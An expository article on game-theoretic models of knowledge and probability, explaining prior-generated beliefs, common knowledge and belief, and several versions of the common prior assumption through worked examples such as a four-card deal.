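# Prior-generated beliefs and the common prior assumption in models of many players' knowledge

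## States, information and beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists often need to describe what several people know, what probabilities they assign to what they don't know, and what each believes about the others' knowledge and probabilities. A player's beliefs are prior-generated if the player could have reached them by starting with a probability distribution over all the ways the world might be (the prior) and conditioning it on what the player has since learned. Under the common prior assumption, the same prior generates every player's beliefs. Economists have relied on this assumption since the late 1960s, although some of its consequences look paradoxical. The best known is that players who share a prior cannot openly disagree, in a technical sense of "openly", about the probability of an event.

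Priors were introduced to avoid an infinite regress of beliefs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) studies games whose players do not know one another's payoffs, such as two sellers competing on price, each ignorant of the other's costs. The first seller's price depends on what that seller expects the rival's payoffs to be, but also on what the rival expects the first seller's payoffs to be, and so on. Harsanyi replaced this sequence with a single "basic probability distribution" that all players know. A lottery determines every player's costs and information, and each player sees only part of the result and uses conditional probability to form beliefs about the rest. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (Harsanyi, 1968) calls a game consistent if such a distribution exists and inconsistent otherwise.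 *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses a set of states, a partition for each player and one prior for both players to prove the result about open disagreement.

### States, cells and posteriors

Aumann's paper has an example with four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. We can picture the states as four cards, of which α and δ are red. A dealer draws one card. Player 1 learns only whether it is in the pair α and β or the pair γ and δ. Player 2 learns only whether it is δ.

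The state space Ω is the set {α, β, γ, δ}. Each state fully describes one way things might be. It specifies which card the dealer drew, and therefore what each player has learned and what probabilities each player holds. A partition Π_i represents player i's information by dividing Ω into cells, and player i cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Player 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and player 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. The symbol Π_i(ω) denotes player i's cell containing the state ω, so Π_2(β) = {α, β, γ}.

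In state ω, player i's posterior is a probability distribution μ_i,ω over the states in the cell Π_i(ω). Cards that were equally likely at the start stay equally likely once a player has ruled out the others, so at α player 1 assigns probability 1/2 to each of α and β, while player 2 assigns 1/3 to each of α, β and γ. The event that the card is red is the set {α, δ}, and each player's probability for it is the fraction of the cards in their cell that are red.

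| State | Player 1's cell | Player 1's probability of red | Player 2's cell | Player 2's probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| β | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| γ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

The last component is a rule π that specifies which basic statements are true in each state. If p is the statement "the card is red", π makes p true at α and δ and false at β and γ. The state space, partitions, posteriors and π together form an *epistemic probability structure*. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) defines this structure for any number of players and gives each player a separate π_i, to model people who understand the same words differently. When all the π_i are equal, the structure has a common interpretation, as in the card example.

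Halpern and Kets impose four conditions. Under A1, the posterior μ_i,ω covers exactly the states in the cell Π_i(ω). Under A2, a player has the same posterior in every state of a cell. This is reasonable because a player whose probabilities differed between α and β could tell the two states apart by that difference. A3 and A4 deal with infinite cells, where some sets of states may not have a probability. Under A3, each player can still assign a probability to every other player's cells, and under A4, to every basic statement. Both hold automatically when there are finitely many states and every set of them has a probability.

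This list does not include a prior. The posteriors were calculated from the equal chances of the four cards, but the structure contains only the posteriors.

The model does make a strong assumption of another sort, which is that each player understands how the other's information depends on the card. This follows because a state fixes both players' cells. At α, player 1 cannot tell whether the dealer drew α or β, but knows that δ is the only card player 2 would have recognised. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem assumes this shared understanding of the partitions, and justified it by arguing that a complete description of a state includes what everyone knows there.

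### A language for talking about the structure

Halpern and Kets use essentially the formal language that Fagin and Halpern introduced in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994). It starts from basic statements such as p, or q for "the card is α or β", and joins them with "not" (¬φ) and "and" (φ ∧ ψ). "If φ then ψ", which logicians write φ ⇒ ψ, is shorthand for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The language also has probability formulas, whose general shape is

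a_1 pr_i(φ_1) + … + a_k pr_i(φ_k) ≥ b,

with rational numbers for a_1, …, a_k and b. In the simplest case, pr_i(φ) ≥ b, player i gives φ a probability of at least b. The sign ≥ is enough for everything else: pr_i(φ) < b is short for ¬(pr_i(φ) ≥ b), pr_i(φ) ≤ b for −pr_i(φ) ≥ −b, and pr_i(φ) = b for the two weak inequalities together. All the probabilities in one such inequality belong to the same player. Hence pr_1(p) > pr_2(p) is not a formula, although pr_1(p) ≥ 1/2 ∧ pr_2(p) < 1/2 is.

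In this setting, believing φ means assigning it probability one, so B_iφ abbreviates pr_i(φ) = 1. Fagin and Halpern's language also has a separate symbol for knowledge, K_iφ, which Halpern and Kets leave out because they need only belief.

A formula is true or false at a state, according to the following rules for a structure with a common interpretation.

- A basic statement is true at ω if π makes it true there.
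- ¬φ is true at ω if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at ω if both φ and ψ are.
- pr_i(φ) ≥ b is true at ω if the states of Π_i(ω) where φ is true have a total probability of at least b under μ_i,ω. Longer sums work the same way, term by term.
- K_iφ is true at ω if φ is true in every state of Π_i(ω).

The third rule also covers beliefs about beliefs, because φ may itself be a formula about somebody's probabilities. For example, B_1(pr_2(p) = 1/3) means that player 1 is certain that player 2 gives "red" a probability of 1/3. The inner formula, pr_2(p) = 1/3, is evaluated first. The statement p is true at α and δ, so the inner formula is true at α, β and γ. It is false at δ, where player 2 has recognised a red card and gives p probability 1. At α and β, player 1 considers only those two states possible. The inner formula is true at both, so player 1 gives it probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the whole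 formula is true. At γ and δ, player 1's cell is {γ, δ}. The inner formula is true only at γ, so player 1 gives it probability 1/2, and the whole formula is false.

We can add another layer in the same way. B_1(pr_2(p) = 1/3) is true at exactly α and β, and at α player 2 gives those two states a total probability of 2/3. So player 2 is not certain that player 1 has read player 2's beliefs correctly. Player 2 gives the remaining 1/3 to γ, where player 1 would think it just as likely that player 2 had seen the red card δ. We can add layers to any depth, and each requires one more pass over the four states. This small structure therefore contains the whole endless sequence of expectations that troubled Harsanyi.

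### Knowledge and probability one

In the card example, every posterior gives positive probability to every state in its cell, so a player is certain of exactly what the player knows. Certainty and knowledge differ once a posterior gives some state in a cell probability zero. Suppose that player 2 learns that the card is not δ and gives α, β and γ the probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the card is γ, player 2 believes q, that the card is α or β, with probability one, even though q is false. Player 2 does not know q at any state, because γ is still in the cell.

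Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, showed that for a single agent with one fixed distribution over finitely or countably many states, the states in which the agent is certain of something false have total probability zero. If φ is false at a state s and yet has probability one, then s lies outside a set of probability one, so s itself has probability zero. The same argument applies to a single cell of one player among many, so players can be certain of something false only in states to which they themselves assigned probability zero.

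Halpern also compared the logics of knowledge and certainty. Knowledge, when modeled with partitions, follows the logic S5: whatever players know is true, they know the consequences of what they know, and they know what they do and do not know. Certainty follows KD45, a slightly weaker logic that replaces the requirement of truth with the requirement that nobody is certain of a contradiction. If every state has positive probability, certainty also follows S5.

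These are laws for ideal reasoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a player's information forms a partition exactly when the player's knowledge obeys all of them. Without the last law, that players know what they do not know, the sets of states they consider possible may overlap without coinciding. The partition model therefore excludes anyone who has failed to think of a possibility and does not realize it.

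### Common knowledge, common belief and components

Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that nobody else knows. If one of them announces it to the class, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common belief replaces knowledge with belief at each step. In symbols, EB_Gφ is true if every player in the group G believes φ, and common belief, CB_Gφ, is true at ω if EB_Gφ, EB_G EB_Gφ and all the longer repetitions are true there. No formula can list all these repetitions, because formulas have finite length, so Halpern and Kets give common belief its own symbol. Common knowledge, C_Gφ, is defined the same way, with knowledge, K_i, in place of belief, B_i.

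Common knowledge involves infinitely many conditions, but when partitions represent the players' information, we can check them all together. From a starting state, we can move to any state in the same cell of some player's partition, then repeat, using the same player or a different one each time. The states reachable in this way form the component of the starting state. Aumann proved that a formula is common knowledge among all the players at ω exactly when it is true throughout the component of ω. "Everyone knows φ" holds at ω exactly when φ is true at every state within one step of ω, "everyone knows that everyone knows φ" holds exactly when φ is true at every state within two steps, and so on until there are no new states to reach.

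In the card example, player 2's cell {α, β, γ} connects α to γ, and player 1's cell {γ, δ} connects γ to δ, so the component of α is the whole of Ω. At α, player 1 assigns red probability 1/2, player 2 assigns it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. The formula pr_1(p) = 1/2 is common knowledge at α because it is true in all four states, but pr_2(p) = 1/3 is not, because it fails at δ.

Components also show how a public announcement can create common knowledge of something everyone already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of three diners, any of whom may have barbecue sauce on their face. Each sees the other two faces but not their own. The possible combinations of clean and messy faces make eight states, all in one component, so it is never common knowledge that somebody is messy, even when all three are and everyone sees two messy faces. Then the cook, who speaks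 up only if at least one face is messy, announces that somebody is messy. Everyone can now tell the state in which all are clean from the rest, so that state becomes a component by itself. Somebody is messy in every state of the other component, so this is common knowledge there.

Common belief has a similar test, except that each step may lead only to a state to which the player whose cell it is gives positive probability. In the earlier example where player 2 dismisses γ, the statement q, "the card is α or β", is common belief at the state α. Both players give positive probability only to α and β, so no step leads out of those two states, and q is true at both. But q is not common knowledge, because γ is still in the component and q is false there. A false statement can even be common belief. The philosopher David Lewis, who brought the term "common knowledge" into use in 1969, had been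 analysing a kind of belief, and he later called the term unfortunate for that reason.

### Valid formulas

Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, call a formula valid in a structure if it is true in every state of the structure, and valid in a class of structures if it is valid in every structure in the class. In the card example, pr_1(p) = 1/2 is valid in the structure but not in the class of all structures, since other posteriors would make it false. K_iφ ⇒ φ is valid in all structures because every state belongs to its own cell. B_iφ ⇒ B_iB_iφ, which means that players who are certain of φ are certain that they are, is also valid in all structures. This formula depends on A2, because if player i's posterior is the same throughout a cell, B_iφ has the same truth value throughout it.

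The formula B_iφ ⇒ φ, by contrast, is not valid in the class of all structures, because the player 2 who dismisses γ is a counterexample. It becomes valid if we exclude every structure in which some player assigns probability zero to a state in that player's own cell. Narrowing a class can add valid formulas but never remove them. Requiring a common prior also narrows the class, and any formula that is valid only under that requirement is a commitment of the common prior assumption.

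## How a prior generates one player's beliefs

An epistemic probability structure contains posteriors but no prior, so we can ask which priors, if any, could have generated a player's posteriors. For a single player, such a prior almost always exists, and there are usually infinitely many.

### The definition

An epistemic probability structure has *prior-generated beliefs*, in the sense of Halpern and Kets, if each player i has a probability space (Ω, F_i, ν_i), where ν_i is the player's prior and F_i is the collection of sets of states to which the prior assigns a probability. With finitely many states, F_i normally contains every set of states. The spaces must meet two conditions.

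- F_i contains every cell of every player. In symbols, Π_j(ω) is in F_i for all players i and j and all states ω.
- In state ω, the sets that have a posterior probability for player i are the parts of F_i's sets that lie inside the cell Π_i(ω). If ν_i(Π_i(ω)) > 0, the posterior probability of each such set E is ν_i(E | Π_i(ω)), which is ν_i(E) divided by ν_i(Π_i(ω)).

For each card in player 2's cell {α, β, γ}, the dealer's prior gives a posterior probability of 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. If a cell has prior probability zero, the division is impossible, and the definition does not constrain the posterior probabilities there.

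*Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) includes the prior in its structures and derives the posteriors from it. The paper assumes countably many states and a positive prior probability for every cell, so the division that gives each posterior is always defined.

### What A1, A2 and A3 rule out

Conditions A1, A2 and A3 from the earlier list follow from the definition and concern only the posteriors. We can see what each one requires by changing the card example so that the condition fails.

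A1 requires a player to give zero probability to everything outside the player's own cell. Suppose that player 1 learns that the card is α or β but still gives 1/4 to each of the four cards. Player 1 then knows q, the statement that the card is α or β, but gives it a probability of only 1/2. In *How common are common priors?*, Hellman and Samet (2012) interpret their version of A1 as requiring players to be certain of whatever they know. No prior could produce player 1's beliefs in this example, because conditioning on {α, β} reduces the probability of γ and δ to zero.

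A2 requires a player's posterior to be the same at every state in a cell. Suppose instead that player 1 gives α and β the probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 if the card is α, but 1/3 and 2/3 if it is β. Let p be the statement that the card is red. The formula pr_1(p) = 1/2 is then true at α but false at β, where player 1 gives red a probability of 1/3. So at α, player 1 gives a probability of only 1/2 to the statement "player 1 gives red a probability of 1/2". A2 rules this out, and Hellman and Samet take A2 to mean that players know their own beliefs. Conditioning a prior on {α, β} could not produce two different distributions either.

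A3 guarantees that each player can assign a probability to the other players' cells. Suppose it fails because player 1 has probabilities only for the pairs {α, β} and {γ, δ}, not for single cards, and let q be the only basic statement. Player 1 can still assign q a probability, which is 1 on learning {α, β} and 0 on learning {γ, δ}. Player 2 gives q a probability of 2/3 at γ and 0 at δ. The formula pr_1(pr_2(q) = 0) ≥ 1/2 then has no truth value at γ, because within player 1's cell pr_2(q) = 0 is true only at δ, and player 1 has no probability for δ alone. The sequence of beliefs about beliefs therefore stops at its second layer.

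The first condition of the definition has Π_i in the 2012 paper by Halpern and Kets and Π_j in the 2014 paper. The 2012 version therefore requires only that players can assign probabilities to their own cells. In this example, player 1's whole pairs would meet that requirement, so the structure would count as prior-generated while violating A3. Both papers state that prior-generated beliefs satisfy A3, so the 2012 wording must be a misprint.

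With the 2014 wording, the three conditions follow quickly. A1 holds because the definition places the posterior on the cell. A2 holds because the prior is conditioned on the same set at any two states in one cell. A3 holds because F_i contains the other players' cells, so their overlaps with player i's cell have a posterior probability. The exception is cells with prior probability zero, where the definition leaves the posterior unspecified, so it could differ between two states of the same cell. Halpern and Kets avoid this problem by assuming that all their structures satisfy A1 to A3.

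### Where the partition comes from

The definition assumes that a player's information forms a partition. Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, also derives this property. The model has one player, a prior μ, and, for each state ω, a posterior and an information set P(ω), the set of states the player considers possible at ω. The information sets may overlap in any way, and P(ω) need not contain ω. Fukuda assumes only that each information set has positive prior probability, and then imposes three conditions.

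- *Invariance*: the prior probability of any event equals the average of its posterior probabilities, weighted by the prior.
- *Entailment*: in each state, the player gives the information set probability one.
- *Self-Evidence*: if the player considers ω′ possible at ω, then any event that has probability at least x at ω also has probability at least x at ω′. For ordinary probabilities, which add up to one, this forces the two posteriors to be equal.

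Fukuda proves that the three conditions hold exactly when each posterior is the prior conditioned on the information set and the information sets form a partition up to sets of prior probability zero.

To derive the partition from the conditions, fix a state ω and let T be the set of all states with the same posterior as ω. Such sets form a partition. By Self-Evidence, P(ω) lies inside T. By Entailment, the player gives P(ω) probability one at every state in T. At any state outside T, the information set contains only states with some other posterior, so the player gives T, and therefore P(ω), probability zero. By Invariance, the prior probability of P(ω) is the average of these ones and zeros, which is the prior probability of T. So P(ω) contains all of T except perhaps a set of probability zero. For any subset E of P(ω), the same averaging gives μ(E) = μ(P(ω)) × (posterior probability of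 E at ω), and dividing by μ(P(ω)) gives the Bayesian formula.

The theorem rules out, for example, a player who hears an alarm when it sounds but draws no conclusion from silence, because no choice of posteriors meets all three conditions. There are two states, "alarm" and "silence", each with prior probability 1/2. In the first, the player considers only "alarm" possible, and in the second, both. If the player conditions on these sets, the posterior probability of "alarm" is 1 in the first state and 1/2 in the second. The average is 3/4 rather than the prior 1/2, so Invariance fails. Giving the player the same posterior in both states would satisfy Self-Evidence, but Entailment would then make the player certain of an alarm even in silence. The average would be 1, so Invariance would still fail.

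If there are countably many states and each has positive prior probability, the information sets form a partition exactly, rather than almost surely, and knowledge coincides with belief of probability one. Fukuda warns that modelers who want to study mistaken beliefs, or players unaware of their own ignorance, may rule out both by assuming such a prior.

The three conditions are less restrictive in larger state spaces. In one of Fukuda's examples, the state is a number drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the player's posterior is always that same uniform distribution. If the number is at least 1/2 or is rational, the player considers only irrational numbers possible. Otherwise the player considers every number possible. All three conditions hold because the rational numbers together have probability zero, yet the information sets overlap, and the player wrongly rules out the rational numbers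 when the state is rational.

### Building a prior from the posteriors

Halpern and Kets call a structure *countably partitioned* if each player's cells can be listed in a finite or infinite sequence. Their Proposition 2.2 states that prior-generated beliefs satisfy A1, A2 and A3. Conversely, every countably partitioned structure that satisfies A1, A2 and A3 has prior-generated beliefs, with priors that give every cell positive probability.

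The proof of the second half constructs the prior. Take one player and number the cells C_1, C_2 and so on. By A2 there is a single posterior for each cell, μ_k for the cell C_k, and by A1 it gives C_k a total probability of one. Choose a positive weight w_k for each cell so that the weights add up to one. If there are N cells, 1/N each will do. If there are infinitely many, equal weights are impossible, since they would add up to zero or infinity, but 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one. Then define

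ν(E) = w_1 μ_1(E ∩ C_1) + w_2 μ_2(E ∩ C_2) + …

for every set E whose part in each cell has a posterior probability. By A3, these sets include the cells of the other players, as the definition requires. The prior probability of C_k is w_k × 1 = w_k, which is positive. If E lies inside C_k, its prior probability is w_k μ_k(E), and conditioning on C_k divides this by w_k and leaves μ_k(E), the posterior we started with.

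In the card example, player 2's cells are {α, β, γ} and {δ}, and each cell gets weight 1/2. The first cell's weight is split equally among its three cards, and δ gets all of the second's, so the prior is 1/6 for each of α, β and γ and 1/2 for δ. Conditioning on {α, β, γ} gives 1/6 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3 for each card, as it should. This prior differs from the dealer's distribution, which gave δ only 1/4. For player 1, whose two cells contain two cards each, the same method happens to give the dealer's 1/4 for every card.

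For an example with infinitely many states, let the states be the positive whole numbers, and let a player learn which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on contains the true one. Suppose the player always gives probability 1/3 to the smaller number in the pair and 2/3 to the larger. To build a prior, give the pairs weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and split each weight in the same proportions. The third pair's weight of 1/8 is then split into 1/24 for 5 and 1/12 for 6. Conditioning on {5, 6} gives the player's beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3.

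### When there are too many cells

The recipe requires every cell to have positive probability, which is impossible if there are uncountably many cells. Cells do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most one, and at most m cells can have probability 1/m or more. Every positive number is at least 1/m for some whole number m, so we can list all the cells with positive probability in one sequence by going through m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any cell not in the sequence has probability zero.

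The definition leaves posteriors unconstrained in cells with probability zero. Suppose somebody draws a number x uniformly from [0, 1] and, separately, tosses a fair coin. A player learns x but not the result of the toss, so each x has its own cell, containing the states "x and heads" and "x and tails". Every cell has prior probability zero. The player might give heads a probability of 0.9 whatever x is, and under the definition these beliefs would still be generated by the prior in which the coin is fair.

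A stricter definition closes this loophole. For Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, a distribution ν is a prior for a player if, for every event E and every event F made up of whole cells,

ν(E ∩ F) = the integral over F of the posterior probability of E, with respect to ν.

In other words, the average posterior must match the prior on every set of cells, including sets that combine uncountably many cells of probability zero. If E is "heads" and F is the whole space, the fair-coin distribution makes the left side 1/2 and the right side 0.9, so it is not a prior for this player. The player does have priors, including one that gives heads probability 0.9 and keeps x uniform, but no prior can give every cell positive probability.

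### The prior set

The weights in the recipe can be chosen freely, and each choice gives a different prior. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observed that when there are finitely many states, a player's priors are exactly the mixtures of the player's posteriors, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In other words, the set of priors is the convex hull of the posteriors. Every prior ν is such a mixture because the probability ν gives a state is the probability it gives the state's cell times the posterior probability of the state given that cell. The weight on each posterior is therefore the prior probability of its cell.

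Weights of zero are allowed, so each posterior is itself a prior. For example, player 2's posterior at δ gives δ probability one. It is a prior for player 2 because the other cell has probability zero, so the prior places no constraint on the posterior there. Hellman and Samet write the condition as a product, p(cell) × (posterior probability of ω) = p(ω), which involves no division and becomes 0 = 0 in such a cell.

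In the card example, player 1's priors are all the distributions that give α and β probability w/2 each and γ and δ probability (1 − w)/2 each, for some w between 0 and 1. Player 2's priors give α, β and γ probability v/3 each and δ probability 1 − v, for some v between 0 and 1. The dealer's distribution belongs to both sets, with w = 1/2 and v = 3/4. A prior shared by all players must belong to every player's set of priors.

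The size of the set of priors depends on how much the player learns. A player who learns nothing has one cell, and the only prior is the posterior. A player who always learns the exact state has a posterior that assigns probability 1 to that state, so every distribution over the states is a prior. With N cells, N − 1 of the weights on the posteriors can be chosen freely, because the weights must sum to 1. A player with at least two cells therefore has infinitely many priors.

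*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states, in which a player learns whether the state is one of the first three or one of the last two. A prior of 1/5 on every state leads to posteriors of 1/3 on each of the first three or 1/2 on each of the last two. So does a prior of 1/6 on each of the first three and 1/4 on each of the last two, which is what the recipe with equal weights produces. Hellman and Pintér infer that posteriors come before priors, because only the posteriors affect what the player does. They are right about behaviour after the player has received the information. Before that, a ticket that pays 1 if the state is one of the last two would be worth 2/5 under the first prior and 1/2 under the second. But the structure does not include that earlier moment, and the truth of every formula in it depends only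 on the posteriors, at least as long as all players interpret the basic statements in the same way.

Hellman and Pintér test a looser standard for priors, which doesn't require a mixture of the player's posteriors, only that the starting probability of every event lie between its lowest and highest posterior probability. In their example, a player learns whether the state is in {ω1, ω2} or is ω3, and in the first case gives ω1 a probability of 0.9 and ω2 a probability of 0.1. The starting distribution (0.1, 0, 0.9) over the three states meets the looser standard but is not a mixture of the posteriors, because conditioning it on {ω1, ω2} gives ω1 probability 1.

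A player with these beliefs could be exploited. Consider a ticket that pays 1 at ω1, costs its holder 9 at ω2, and pays nothing at ω3. Under the starting distribution it is worth 0.1, so the player would buy it for 0.05. After the information arrives, it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 in the first cell and 0 in the second, so the player would sell it back for 0.01, losing 0.04 in every state.

Hellman and Pintér proved that a starting distribution exposes the player to such a money pump exactly when it lies outside the set of mixtures. If the distribution is a mixture, the value of any ticket beforehand is an average of its possible values afterwards, so a ticket that is certain to be worth nothing later must be worth nothing now. If the distribution lies outside the set, then by a standard result in geometry some linear function separates it from the mixtures, and any linear function of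 probabilities is the expected value of some ticket.

This argument restricts which priors can generate given posteriors, but it leaves the posteriors themselves almost unrestricted. Suppose that player 1 is certain of a red card whatever happens, giving α probability one on learning {α, β} and δ probability one on learning {γ, δ}. A prior that gives α and δ probability 1/2 each generates these beliefs. Any other beliefs, however dogmatic or eccentric, also have a prior if the player's probabilities satisfy A1, A2 and A3. For countably partitioned structures, then, requiring each player to have some prior excludes nothing beyond what those conditions already exclude, and it makes no new formula valid.

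## One prior for everybody, and information that had probability zero

Almost any player's beliefs come from some prior, but there may be no single prior that produces every player's beliefs. In the card example, player 1's priors all give α the same probability as β, and γ the same as δ, while player 2's all give α, β and γ the same probability. The dealer's distribution is therefore the only one in both players' prior sets.

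In an example adapted from Hellman and Pintér, player 2 learns the card's colour instead, and the players have no common prior. On learning that the card is red, player 2 gives α and δ probability 1/2 each, and on learning that it is not red, player 2 is certain that the state is β. Player 1's posteriors still require a common prior to give α and β equal probability, and likewise γ and δ. Player 2's posteriors now require α and δ to have equal probability, so all four states must be equally probable. Player 2's certainty about β also requires γ to have probability zero, so all four probabilities would have to be zero, but they must sum to one.

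### The definition

Halpern and Kets state the common prior assumption as two requirements. There must be a single probability space (Ω, F, ν) such that:

- ν generates the beliefs of every player, which means that the definition of prior-generated beliefs holds with ν as each player's prior, and
- ν gives positive probability to the component of every state.

They describe the requirement on components as technical, but without it players with a common prior could openly disagree. Suppose there are three states, a, b and c, and both players have the cells {a} and {b, c}. If the prior assigns probability one to a, it doesn't constrain the posteriors on {b, c}, so player 1 can give b a probability of 0.9 while player 2 gives it 0.1. If the state is b, each player knows the other's probability, and because {b, c} is a whole component, the disagreement is common knowledge. If the prior must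 give {b, c} positive probability, both posteriors must equal the prior conditioned on {b, c}, so they are equal. Halpern and Kets credit Halpern, in *Characterizing the Common Prior Assumption* (2000), with showing that Aumann's theorem needs this requirement.

The same device works on any structure. If we add one state that every player would recognise and put the whole prior on it, every old cell has prior probability zero, so the prior generates everybody's beliefs, whatever they are. The players' knowledge and beliefs in the old states do not change, so a formula that was false in one of those states is still false there. Requiring a common prior therefore adds no valid formulas unless the prior must also give positive probability to the rest of the structure. Halpern and Kets nevertheless leave out the requirement on components in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, and call the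 common prior assumption "essentially just" the case of identical priors.

### Disagreement that players believe in but do not know of

If every component has positive probability, players cannot have common knowledge that they disagree, but they can still have common belief that they do. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives a four-state example in which each player is certain of one state in each cell.

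| Player | Cell | State the player is certain of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, d} | d |
| 1 | {b, c} | b |
| 2 | {a, b, c} | c |
| 2 | {d} | d |

The prior gives d probability one. The only cells with positive prior probability are player 1's {a, d} and player 2's {d}, and in both the player is certain of d, as conditioning the prior requires. Player 1's cell {a, d} connects a to d, and player 2's cell {a, b, c} connects a to b and c, so all four states form one component, which has prior probability one. The structure therefore satisfies the common prior assumption as Halpern and Kets define it.

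Now let p be true only at b. At b, player 1 gives p probability one and player 2 gives it zero. The players hold the same beliefs at c as at b, and at both states neither gives any probability to a or d. It is therefore common belief at b that player 1 is certain of p and player 2 is certain that p is false. This is not common knowledge, because player 2 cannot rule out a, where player 1 would be certain of d and would give p probability zero. Yang and Brandenburger trace the disagreement to a gap between information and certainty. Player 1 has learned only that the state is b or c, but holds the probabilities of somebody who has learned that it is b.

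This example refutes a proposition in the 2012 paper by Halpern and Kets. The proposition implies that, for players with a common interpretation and a single component, it can never be common belief that one player's probability for a statement is below 0.1 while another's is above 0.9. In the example, this is common belief at b. The proof would work for common knowledge, which depends on the whole component, but common belief at b depends only on b and c.

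The states a and d could be attached to any other finite structure. State a joins one of player 2's cells, where it has posterior probability zero. Player 1 cannot tell a from d but is certain of d in the cell that contains them. Player 2 recognises d, and any other players recognise both states. If this is done once for each component and the prior is divided among the copies of d, every component has positive prior probability and nobody's probabilities in the original states change. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, report a general observation of this kind, which they credit to the economist Barton Lipman. Because Halpern and Kets leave knowledge out of their language, the component version of the assumption therefore excludes no formula of theirs that could be true in a finite structure. It excludes formulas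 only in a language that can also express common knowledge.

Hellman and Pintér define a version that closes this gap. A nonempty set of states is *belief-closed* if every player gives the set probability one at each state in it. Every component is belief-closed, and so is {b, c} in the four-state example. A *universal common prior* gives positive probability to every belief-closed set. In the four-state example, player 1's priors are mixtures of certainty of d and certainty of b, and player 2's are mixtures of certainty of d and certainty of c. The only distribution in both sets is certainty of d, which gives {b, c} probability zero, so the example has no universal common prior. Hellman and Pintér prove for finite structures that a universal common prior exists exactly when every belief-closed set, taken as a structure by itself, has a common prior. A common prior with no positivity requirement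 exists if at least one belief-closed set has a common prior.

### Positive probability for every cell

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, distinguishes a prior that is *consistent with* the players' beliefs from one that *generates* them. A consistent prior gives the right posterior at every cell that has positive prior probability. A generating prior also gives every cell of every player positive probability, so every posterior comes from it by conditioning. Lipman's common prior assumption requires a generating prior. So does Stephen Morris's work from the early 1990s onward, where a common prior must have "full support". Hellman and Pintér explain this requirement, which applies to cells, so a state inside a cell may still have probability zero. In *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, Halpern and Kets use "generate" for what Lipman calls consistency, but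 they also assume that every cell has positive prior probability.

For a single player with countably many cells, a consistent prior can always be replaced by a generating one, because the recipe that builds a prior from posteriors gives every cell positive weight. With several players this can fail, since one player's posteriors may force the common prior to give another player's cell probability zero. In Bonanno and Nehring's example, a game theorist's name is spelled "Harsaniy" at state a and "Harsanyi" at state b. Player 1 knows the spelling and has the cells {a} and {b}. Player 2 has the single cell {a, b} and is certain of a, so player 2's only prior assigns probability one to a. Every distribution is a prior for player 1, so this is also the players' only common prior, and it assigns probability zero to player 1's cell {b}.

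Player 1's prior set is the line segment from certainty of a to certainty of b, and player 2's is the single point at one end of it. According to Hellman and Pintér, a finite structure has a common prior with full support exactly when the relative interiors of the players' prior sets share a point. Such a point is a distribution that mixes each player's posteriors with all the weights positive, as the dealer's distribution does.

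The difference between these versions changes which formulas are valid. Let p be the statement that the name is spelled "Harsanyi", which is true only at b, and consider the formula

B_1(p ∧ B_2¬p),

which means that player 1 believes "p, and player 2 believes not p". At b, player 2 gives a probability one, and p is false at a, so B_2¬p is true at b. So is p, and player 1 is certain of b, so the whole formula is true there. The structure also satisfies the component version of the assumption. Its two states form one component, and the prior on a gives that component probability one. The prior is even universal, because the only belief-closed sets are {a} and {a, b}. So neither the component version nor the universal version makes ¬B_1(p ∧ B_2¬p) valid.

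The cell version rules out the formula. Suppose that ν is a common prior that gives every cell positive probability, that the players have a common interpretation, and that the formula is true at some state. Let E be the set of states where p is true and player 2 is certain that it is false. Player 1's cell C at that state has positive prior probability, and player 1 gives E a posterior probability of one, so ν(E) ≥ ν(C) > 0. Now take any cell D in which player 2 is certain that p is false. The part of D where p is true has prior probability ν(D) × 0 = 0. E is a union of at most countably many such parts, so ν(E) = 0, a contradiction. In the spelling example, the first step fails because player 1's cell {b} has prior probability zero.

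Lipman gives nearly the same belief as an example of what a common prior excludes. In his example, an agent is certain that an unknown quantity is low and that the other agent gives "low" probability zero. The argument proves the stronger claim that player 1 must give E probability zero.

It is surprising that a consistency assumption excludes this, because people are often sure that somebody else is confidently wrong, as they may be when correcting a colleague's spelling. But the exclusion depends on player 2 being absolutely certain. If player 2 gives b a probability of 0.001, then the distribution 0.999 on a and 0.001 on b is a common prior that gives every cell positive probability, and player 1 can be sure that player 2 is almost sure of a falsehood.

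### Mistaken beliefs

A player is mistaken at a state if the player is certain of something false there. None of the versions so far prevents this, not even the cell version. Suppose both players have the single cell {a, b} and are certain of a. The prior that puts probability one on a generates their beliefs in Lipman's sense, but both are mistaken at b.

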